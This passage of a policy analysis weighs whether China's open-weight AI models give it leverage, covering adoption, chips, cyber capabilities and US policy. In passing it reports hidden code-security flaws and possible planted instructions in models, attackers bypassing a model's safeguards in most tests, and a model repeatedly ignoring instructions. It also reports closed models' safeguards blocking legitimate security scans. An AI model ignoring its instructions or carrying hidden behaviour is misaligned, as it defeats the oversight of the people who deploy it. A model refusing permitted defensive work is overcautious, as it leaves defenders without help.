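The evidence that Chinese models influence their users is weaker than the evidence that the models have spread. The committees' examples of hidden risks, as Bot Mutiny describes them, concern computer security rather than users' beliefs. To show that bias in the models gives Beijing power, researchers would have to compare people who use Chinese models with similar people who use others, and find that their opinions had diverged.

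### Hidden security flaws

The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive topic. Tests that used only ordinary requests would miss the problem.

The finding doesn't show that anyone planted the flaw. Training a model to avoid certain subjects might by itself disrupt its work when those subjects come up. To gain power from such a flaw, China would have to know about it and be able to exploit the resulting code. An accidental flaw could just as easily help a criminal or an American spy.

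The committees accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, because a file of weights can't send messages by itself. But if a company gives an AI agent access to its code, its records and the internet, a hidden instruction in the agent's model could do real harm.

Free distribution most clearly helps an attacker who wants to breach security, because every company that adapts a compromised model might inherit the flaw. Companies further down the supply chain might not know which model they are using, and the attacker would need no continuing relationship with any of them. Nobody has shown that Beijing has used an open model in this way, but a single successful attack could matter more than years of lost sales. Hacking with open models is a separate danger, because the user does the hacking and can be from any country.

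### Developer habits

Developers who know a model well may keep choosing it. In its summer report, Hugging Face wrote that Qwen had become "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing models to adapt. Luong warns that American companies could lose users and, with them, influence over technical standards.

But so far, developers have switched models quickly. European models accounted for 58 per cent of new derivatives in January 2024, largely because of the French company Mistral, but only 4 per cent by February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026, when Qwen's reached 69 per cent. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37 per cent to zero within a year, at least among the ten most-used models.

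Mistral and Meta both lost ground after their early leads, which suggests that early popularity doesn't lock developers in. Developers can load models from different countries with much the same software, so they have little to relearn when they switch. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model lasts only about six weeks on average. A company has to keep publishing good models to stay popular, and that limits how badly it can treat its users.

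Qwen's lead may last longer, because Alibaba publishes models in many sizes and updates them often. Qwen had held at least 40 per cent of new derivatives since May 2025. But American developers are competing harder. 凤凰网科技 reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has reached 2.44 million downloads and one of Meta's new models 1.25 million. Both figures are far below Qwen's, but Meta lost its own lead quickly, and Qwen could too.

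### Chip compatibility

A popular open model could also increase demand for chips. If Chinese models ran best on Chinese hardware, foreign companies that chose those models would have a reason to buy the chips too. Unlike the models, the chips can't be copied for free, so the supplier would be able to withhold them.

Chinese developers have started to move in this direction. According to Hugging Face, they are releasing models that explicitly support Chinese chips, and Alibaba has invested in chips designed to run models. But most models on the site still work best on Nvidia chips.

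The figures for training are similar. In the autumn report, developers had used Nvidia hardware for 41.6 per cent of the leading models, slightly more than in June. About half of the leading models had no published hardware information, and Nvidia's share of the rest was around four-fifths. For now, foreign use of Chinese models probably creates more business for Nvidia than for Chinese chipmakers. American export controls could change that by giving Chinese developers less reason to support chips they can't buy.

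### Who gains from a free model

Suppose a company pays an American developer $3 million a year for a closed model that costs the developer $1 million to run. The company then switches to a free Chinese model and pays a local cloud provider $500,000 to run it, which just covers the provider's costs. Alternatively, it pays Alibaba $1 million for a hosted service that costs Alibaba $600,000 to run. In millions of dollars a year, the gains and losses are:

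| The company and its new model | Company | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company, free weights | +2.5 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Kenyan company, free weights | +2.5 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Kenyan company, Alibaba's paid service | +2.0 | −2.0 | +0.4 |

In the first case, both the company and the developer are American, so the United States as a whole is $500,000 a year better off. In the second, the United States loses $2 million, Kenya gains it, and China gets nothing. If the Chinese government covers its developer's losses, Chinese taxpayers are in effect paying part of a Kenyan company's bill. The Chinese developer earns money only in the third case, where it can also cut the customer off.

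A government that cares how strong its rival is would see this differently. With the rivalry coefficient ψ at 0.5, China's payoff would rise by 1 in the second case, half of what the United States lost, even though no Chinese company had earned anything. In the first case, China's payoff would fall by 0.25 because the United States had gained. A China that cared about relative gains would want Kenyans to use its free models and Americans to avoid them. The House chairmen also want Americans to avoid them.

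The example covers one year and leaves out what the American developer would have done with the money. If enough customers in other countries left, American developers would have less to spend on research and training their next models. That could help China catch up at the frontier, even if China earned nothing from those customers. Free models would harm the United States most if having the best model decides the contest, and much less if advantage comes from using AI widely, since American companies can use free Chinese models too.

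## Military and cyber uses

Competition is closest to zero-sum in weapons, because the value of one country's weapons depends on what its rival has. If a rival doubles its missiles, for example, a missile defence loses much of its value even though it works as well as before. In the first section's formula, ψ is close to 1 for military capability.

American officials describe military AI in zero-sum terms. The Department of War said in a January 2026 press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, that its new strategy will "extend our lead in military AI deployment". A White House fact sheet from June, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, mentions "technological overmatch against every adversary", which two armed forces can't both have over each other.

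Even in military and cyber uses, a race can be negative-sum, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because both sides pay for weapons that may leave the balance between them unchanged. The value of a military lead also doesn't show whether the lead comes from having the best model or from making better use of a good one.

### Money and reorganisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argued that to adopt a new way of fighting, armed forces need both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how they recruit, train and operate. This is adoption-capacity theory. A state that can't afford an innovation may look for an alternative, such as an alliance. Fewer states manage to adopt an innovation that requires a lot of reorganisation.

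Horowitz examined aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism. Suicide terrorism most clearly separates the need for money from the need for organisational change, because it costs little but forces a group to change how it recruits and fights. Horowitz expected rigid organisations to resist the change, and used a group's age to measure its rigidity. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, replied that the management research behind the theory doesn't support this measure, and that size would be a better one. Their objection matters for AI too, because it is hard to know before a war which armed forces are flexible enough to use a new technology well.

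If advantage comes from deployment, open-weight models remove only part of the barrier to military use. An army can get a good model for free, but it still needs chips to run it. It also has to decide which officers may act on the model's advice, and train them to notice when the advice is wrong. Two armies with the same model could therefore end up with very different abilities.

### Electricity in the British and Russian forces

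Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply Ding's ideas about general-purpose technologies to armed forces. They expect such a technology to improve a military through many separate uses, including routine ones such as calculating a budget. It also makes the factories that supply the military more productive. Both effects take decades. Armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology should therefore gain the most, since most of the engineers and improvements are there.

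Electricity is a historical example of a technology with many military uses. The telegraph helped the Prussian army mobilise quickly and win in 1870. After inventors developed practical generators in the 1870s, searchlights became common, and armed forces adopted electrically fired guns and eventually radio. By 1914 about half of the British battle fleet had a system that fired a ship's guns together from a single trigger. British radio intelligence could track German ships, and its codebreaking led to the exposure of the Zimmermann telegram, Germany's secret offer of an alliance to Mexico.

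Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in its war with Japan in 1904. But it had a weak electrical industry, and its output of electricity per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia couldn't take full advantage of military electrification.

Submarines appeared in the same period as electrification but had far fewer uses, so comparing Russia's adoption of the two can test whether it was simply bad at adopting new weapons. A military that is slow at everything should fall behind in both, while one that lacks an electrical industry should fall behind mainly in electrification.

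In a 2018 article that Ding and Dafoe quote, Horowitz suggested that if civilian and military algorithms are similar, AI could spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States, China and others. He added that this might not happen if the most important military uses come only from military research, or if computing is too expensive for most countries. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is different from adopting it throughout an army, just as buying one generator is different from electrifying the army.

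Open models have made Horowitz's scenario more likely, because even a poor country can now get a model close to the frontier. But the electricity case is still a good reason to doubt that access alone will equalise armed forces. It is weaker evidence about timing, because software spreads faster than generators and wiring, and because Ding and Dafoe were writing before ChatGPT.

### What the two militaries have announced

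The Pentagon's strategy has seven "pace-setting projects", each led by one person. They include Swarm Forge, which will try out new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Agent Network, which will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours, not years". These are aims, and the press release contains no test results.

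| American measure | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Projects for swarms, battle agents and simulation (January 2026) | The Pentagon has set goals and deadlines |
| GenAI.mil (January 2026) | The Pentagon is giving its staff access to commercial models, including Gemini and Grok |
| Agreements with eight AI companies (May 2026) | The companies will put their AI on classified networks |
| National security memorandum (June 2026) | The president has ordered faster adoption |

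GenAI.mil comes closest to wide deployment because it is available to a workforce of more than three million. However, using Gemini to summarise a document is different from using an AI weapon, and the number of people with access doesn't show how often they use the system or whether it improves their work.

The June memorandum also shows that the government worries about depending on suppliers. It tells agencies to bring in models from several companies and to adapt open-source technology as well as commercial products. Agencies must also ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces rely on. Forces could meet that requirement more easily by running an open-weight model on their own machines than by using a closed model that its developer runs.

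Evidence about the spread of AI through China's armed forces, known in Chinese as *zhinenghua* ("intelligentisation"), is more indirect. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release open-weight systems with formidable coding, reasoning and agentic abilities. It treats these systems as a serious threat to the United States. The report's findings show what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) could use, but not what its units have put into service.

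Procurement records can't fully show which models the PLA or American forces use, because units can download a published model without signing a contract with its developer. Both militaries can use a published Chinese model, so it gives the PLA an advantage only if the PLA does more with it than American forces do.

Ding's working paper "The Best of Both Worlds?" finds that China lags significantly behind the United States in how far its military and commercial sectors share research, know-how, infrastructure and investment. Ding notes that Chinese assessments also describe a vast gap. Many American policymakers, however, think that China is better at turning commercial technology into military strength. If Ding is right, American forces are better placed to benefit from a general-purpose technology. But his measure covers the use of technology in general, and the two militaries could differ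 less in how well they use language models.

Faster adoption doesn't always make a military stronger, although Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in the January press release that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Ding's article "Machine Failing" (2024) traces several military accidents to software design decisions made with too little input from users, sometimes decades earlier. His cases include the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the Patriot missiles that hit friendly forces in 2003. He also notes that computerised warning systems caused nuclear near-misses during the Cold War. A similar error could now harm both countries, including the one slower to adopt AI.

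### Cyber as a test case

If the best model alone can bring a military advantage, that advantage should be easiest to see in hacking, because the targets are already digital and an attacker doesn't need factories or a reorganised army.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Anthropic limited access to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

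Other developers soon caught up, at least partly. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. The chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity.

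According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's model of that name built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12 and 14 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about free competitors. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, also found in September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's finding is a comparison with other open models, so it doesn't by itself confirm that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview.

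Government testers had already seen open models approaching the closed frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with older closed models, as did Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later placed its successor, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

| Open model | Evaluator | Closed equivalent | Approximate lag |
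|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, other cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (announced August 2026) | Fasano and colleagues, exploit-building | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | Closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |

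The last two rows conflict. If GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind when it appeared, it matched the best models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry's result therefore counts against the chairmen's claim that the six-month lag has disappeared. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at cyber tasks as a whole.

A test by the security firm Irregular supports this. In simulations of complete, multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once in 3 of 13 scenarios, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading models. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would make it risky for its users.

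A lead of four to seven months can be valuable to an intelligence agency, which may need only one way into an important network. The case for racing is therefore stronger here than in ordinary business. But the lead is temporary, and defenders can reduce its value by fixing flaws before others find them.

### When everyone gets the same tool

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't choose who uses them. Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, write that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Critics told them that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. In Anthropic's simulated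 tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same approaches failed against safeguarded Claude models.

By June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were telling organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think governments can keep powerful hacking tools out of the wrong hands. Withholding one model doesn't help for long if other developers publish similar ones.

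Attacks in South Korea may be an early example. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. The attacker would not have needed to steal the model or get Beijing's permission to use it.

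The breaches don't show how much the model contributed, since a skilled attacker might have succeeded without it and the banks may have had poor defences. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release, which he considers a reason not to ban open models. The Korean case doesn't contradict him, because it involved a different model. But the lack of known attacks is only modest evidence of safety, since investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

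Open models could also help draw great powers into smaller wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that aren't directly between great powers. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. The chance that one of them leads to a great-power war depends on whether great powers join opposing sides, whether the fighting escalates, and whether they can then de-escalate. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could make the first two more likely and the third harder, for instance by leaving leaders less time to decide.

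For terrorism, they multiply three quantities:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI help with planning would probably increase the number of attempted attacks and their success rate. They are less sure about severity, because an attacker still faces practical obstacles that a model can't remove. They don't estimate the size of these effects, but if AI doubled the number of attempts and made each one 50 per cent more likely to succeed, while the damage from a successful attack stayed the same, expected harm would triple.

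Kempkey and colleagues' best example of skills spreading between groups is about drones. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Reports say that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly drones, although the attacks had begun to increase before those reports. The researchers acknowledge that human skill has spread so far, not knowledge of AI. All their conclusions depend on smaller states and armed groups getting sufficiently capable AI, which open-weight releases would make easier.

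### How both powers can lose

Harm from other actors changes the arithmetic of rivalry. Let h₁ and h₂ stand for the damage that criminals, terrorists and smaller states do to each power:

U₁ = m₁ − ψm₂ − h₁

U₂ = m₂ − ψm₁ − h₂

If ψ is 1, the capabilities cancel out and the total is −(h₁ + h₂). Suppose that China is the second state, that publishing a model raises its capability by 2, and that attackers then use the model to do 3 units of damage to each country. China ends up 1 worse off and the United States 5 worse off, so China gains relative to the United States even though both lose.

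This depends on each government caring about its own losses, whatever its rival loses. If each also counted its rival's losses as gains, equal losses would cancel out and the contest would be zero-sum again. A government might think that way about a lost warship, but it is much less likely to accept thefts from its banks because the same criminals have robbed its rival.

The Korean breaches hurt an American ally, so they aren't evidence that China has suffered too. But people who want to attack Chinese companies can use the same models, and publishing a model in China doesn't protect Chinese networks from it. How much each country loses will depend on how quickly it fixes its software and how tempting a target it is.

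### What defenders gain

Open models also help people protect their systems. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos. Zhipu argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few customers of closed-model companies.

After an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, the model-sharing website Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself because closed models failed to help, according to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Its author's team had a similar problem when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request for a security scan. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that open models make cyber defence easier.

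These cases show that safeguards can block legitimate work. Publishing the weights is one remedy, but closed-model developers can also give verified defenders fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That works for organisations the developer knows and trusts, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may never get access.

Delaying the release of a comparable open model by a few months may also prevent a lot of harm, even if everyone eventually gets the same capability, provided defenders fix the flaws they find. Suppose defenders with early access know of 10,000 flaws and fix 30 per cent of those that remain each month. If the open model appears after four months, attackers can still use about 2,400 of the flaws. If it appears after seven months, only about 800 are left.

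Defence is also less zero-sum than attack when both countries use the same software. A fix that an American company publishes for a common program protects Chinese users too. The fix may close off an intelligence agency's way into its rival's networks, so a government that expects to attack will sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret, even though this leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it.

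Rivals have cooperated on this kind of shared danger before. In "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024), Ding describes how the United States shared basic nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, because an accidental or unauthorised explosion anywhere would threaten everyone. But the United States withheld more complex safety technology from China in the 1990s. Ding argues that complex technology is harder to share because scientists have to work together closely and trust each other not to reveal secrets. Washington and Beijing could probably tell each other about flaws in software they both use fairly easily. Helping each other test dangerous models would be much harder, because each side would learn something about how capable the other's models were.

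## How open models changed what governments count as progress

Whether the United States and China warn each other about dangerous models depends partly on what each government wants from AI. In 2017 China aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and American officials have long talked about technological leadership. Since 2025 both governments have put more emphasis on getting their AI used, partly because Chinese open models have spread.

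### From dominance to the largest ecosystem

Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global AI dominance, according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order listed human flourishing, competitiveness and national security as its purposes, but included no test for whether the United States was dominant.

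The AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and academic research. It left developers free to decide whether to publish their weights, but called on the government to create a supportive environment for those who did. It also proposed exporting the whole AI stack to any country willing to join an American alliance, so that allies would not turn to rivals.

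Both proposals concern who uses American AI, but the administration still expected one winner. Its website for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and promises that "our Nation will win". The government broadcaster VOA wrote in an editorial that the United States must lead in "developing and deploying" AI to reduce the world's reliance on systems from adversaries. On this view, each foreign customer who chooses an American system is a gain for the United States and a loss for China.

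The September 2026 order that renamed AI "super intelligence" kept this aim. Stanciuc reports that Trump posted a copy also signed by executives from six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Existing rules, contracts and grants kept the old term. The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with the statement that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. The explanation underneath is the old sentence about ecosystems with the new name in it, though the opening alone could be read as describing a race to build a particular machine. One of the three orders that the site highlights is about exporting American technology "from chips to models to standards".

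Only one country can have the "largest" AI ecosystem, which is the administration's measure of success. If the American ecosystem grows from 100 to 200 while China's grows from 80 to 240, the United States loses by that measure even though its own ecosystem has doubled.

It is also unclear what belongs to an ecosystem. The United States is far ahead in computing power, while China is ahead in downloads of open models. Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model, so either country could claim it. The most popular technology in one layer of the stack also does not set standards for the other layers, since most of the Chinese models that developers download still work best on Nvidia chips.

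Other American institutions have begun to question whether having the best model is the right measure of progress. In her paper for Congress's US-China commission, Luong writes that open models create "alternative pathways to AI leadership", such as using AI in factories.

### What China says it wants

China's AI Plus policy of August 2025 covers open-source AI as well as targets for AI devices and agents. In it, the State Council called for open-source projects and development tools with "international influence" and encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' evaluations.

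The chairmen of the two US House committees that investigated Chinese models cite the State Council's phrase "international influence" as evidence that Beijing wants lasting dependence (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). The phrase doesn't establish that, because many countries can have influence at once, and a university that publishes popular software has influence without being able to cut anyone off. The chairmen's evidence about dependence comes from researchers at a state academy, whose views may or may not be official policy.

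The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) are more competitive. In October 2025, the party's Central Committee called for full implementation of AI Plus and for China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, a military metaphor for ground that one side holds against another. China's leaders, like America's, can therefore put deployment first and still see AI as a contest for the top position.

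Chan (2026) told Congress that China's approach also covers the whole stack, from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. If he is right that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI, they won't necessarily see a Chinese model that trails the best American one by three months as a failure, provided that Chinese firms can use it.

China presents its policy to other countries as cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China suggested basing in Shanghai, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with developing countries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, makes the same case, contrasting China's "win-win approach" with American attempts to build an exclusive bloc.

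Developing countries gain from free models, but China could also gain customers for its cloud services and a larger say in technical standards. Its offers can therefore be both generous and self-interested, and they aren't evidence that Beijing regards its competition with the United States as positive-sum.

Reports in July 2026 that Beijing might restrict foreign access to its best models do not fit this account well. But in November the House chairmen still wrote only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" restrictions, and Chinese developers had kept publishing their models' weights.

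Companies may close their models without a government order. In 2025, Alibaba published many smaller Qwen models but withheld the weights of its largest ones, sold as Max. A developer that wants revenue has good reason to do this. If more Chinese models become closed, that alone won't show that the government has changed its policy.

### The American push for a ban

In Washington, open models became a more urgent subject when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Parts of the Trump administration had been trying for more than a year to stop American companies using Chinese models. 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Axios, describes several attempts in 2025:

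- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered issuing a warning about the labs.
- The White House considered letting companies use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks.
- The Commerce Department circulated a draft rule in the summer against Chinese open models, based on its powers over supply chains.

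Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped the draft rule. That same summer, the Action Plan praised open models. The two positions are compatible if the government wants American open models and not Chinese ones, but that distinction is hard to enforce. Zhipu is on the Entity List, and anyone can still download its models.

Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. A regulator could stop an American cloud company from advertising Kimi, but would struggle to find a renamed copy on a private server. People close to the government told Axios that officials now preferred to stress the risks of Chinese models, which could deter companies without a formal ban.

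The arguments were partly about how Moonshot had built K3. A White House official accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan (2026), in *White House*). If K3 did depend on American chips and answers from American models, tighter controls on both might slow its successors, while a ban on using K3 would not affect its training.

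Chinese state media portrayed the reported ban as a sign of weakness. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who said the United States feared losing a technological monopoly and that restrictions would not stop China's progress. The experts had an obvious reason to discourage a ban, but their claim about China's progress is plausible because Chinese developers earn little from American companies that download their models.

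### The companies' letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that American leadership "will be judged not by one frontier AI model" but by whether an open ecosystem spreads into every sector. Factories, hospitals and farms would use cheap specialised models for most jobs and frontier models only for the hardest ones.

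The signatories asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They accepted that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction.

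Most of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips, Dell sells servers and Microsoft rents out computing power to people who run models, so free models can enlarge their markets. Meta and Mistral publish open models, Hugging Face distributes them, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back startups that want cheap models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to closed frontier models, did not sign.

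Closed-model companies have interests too, because they charge for their models and would benefit if free competitors disappeared. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies propose that the government ban open models. David Sacks, whom 观察者网 describes as a White House AI adviser, called the leading closed labs a duopoly by model revenue.

The letter never mentions China. Its arguments apply equally to an American hospital that runs Qwen and one that runs an American model, and two of its signatories, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, are European. It is therefore a good answer to anyone who wants to restrict open weights in general, but it doesn't address objections based only on a model's Chinese origin.

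### The bill and the House report

Congress has mostly looked for ways to promote American open models while discouraging Chinese ones. Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would identify what keeps people from using American open models and help developers overcome it. The department would also assess models from adversary countries for security flaws, censorship and misuse.

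The department would have to publish a comparison of the two groups' adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. The law would then require American officials to measure how widely people use the models as well as how good they are. But the bill defines an American model as one developed and made available by "U.S. persons", and it is unclear how the department would classify Composer 2. Evans still calls AI leadership "a race America cannot afford to lose".

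The House chairmen's report of 20 November went further, with 12 recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, tracking which models companies use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying, and setting rules with allies. IANS describes the first as a national effort to develop models that companies can download and adapt. The chairmen also want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure.

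An "AI bill of materials" would list the AI models used in a product. That would address hidden origins more directly than a ban, because customers can't avoid a model they don't know they're using. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese models.

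The chairmen support their case with Chinese military procurement records. In July, a tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training facility required suppliers to integrate DeepSeek. A second military project specified four Chinese companies' models, which had to work offline on an isolated network. Major American companies use some of the same model families. The records are good evidence that the Chinese military wants these models. But Airbnb's use of Qwen does not help that military, and an American ban would not stop it from using the models.

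By early December, these proposals had produced little binding law:

| Proposal | Main effect | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or broad restriction | Keep American companies from using Chinese models | Officials discussed it in July 2026 |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promote American open models and publish comparisons | Passed a House subcommittee in September |
| Disclosure rule | Make companies reveal their use of Chinese models | Officials discussed it before mid-November |
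| House chairmen's recommendations | Build American models, trace Chinese ones and bar them from sensitive work | Published in November, with no legal force |

### Three policies from the same figures

Everyone in this debate points to the rise of Chinese open models in the download figures, but people draw very different conclusions from it.

Among those who favour restrictions, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that wide adoption of Chinese models gives China's Communist Party leverage and spreads security flaws "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". It wants Americans to judge these models by what they can do, not only by how far they lag behind. A model a few months behind could still be good enough for users to become dangerously dependent on it. Download counts do not measure this dependence, however, because many users could replace the model quickly.

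People who want public support for American models see the same figures as evidence of a missing product. The House report found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance buyers want. Two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The missing-product view fits the evidence from Airbnb and DoorDash better, because both chose Chinese models for ordinary business reasons. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money, which suggests that warnings will achieve little without a cheap alternative.

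The Global Times cites a surge in the use of open models to argue that the United States should work with other countries instead of labelling their models as risky. It reports that open models handled 62 per cent of the text on Vercel's AI Gateway, an American service that connects apps to models, on 22 August and 54 per cent on 25 August. It attributes the surge mainly to Chinese models. But these figures come from a single service, and the share fell by eight percentage points in three days. Even a stable share would show only that developers like Chinese models, which would alarm a government worried about relative gains.

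The policies also put the costs on different people. A restriction would make American users pay for more expensive or less suitable models. Taxpayers would pay for a subsidy meant to help the United States beat China, but Chinese companies could also use the resulting competitive open-weight model for free. The Global Times is therefore wrong to suggest that the United States could keep an open-source ecosystem to itself.

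### What Trump and Xi agreed

While Congress debated Chinese models, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits. After the September 2026 meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel helps only if each side thinks an accident or misunderstanding could hurt it and its officials will pass on bad news. It can work even if the two countries don't agree on who should lead in AI.

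The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without saying what they were. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

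In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Bessent's version would cover many more decisions, from choosing targets to intercepting missiles, but it has no text, so nobody can tell whether a person must approve each strike or only supervise a system that makes thousands of decisions.

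Both governments describe some AI dangers as shared, which fits the military and cyber cases in which both can lose. But neither leader is known to have offered to slow development, share tests of dangerous models or limit the release of weights. An incident channel between two governments is also of limited use for open models, because the person who causes an incident may live in neither country.

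### What other countries want

Few other governments expect to lead the world in AI, and many describe success as having useful systems that nobody can take away. India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 104 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Its slogan is "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". The mission funds shared computing power and Indian models, among other things, so it covers both invention and use.

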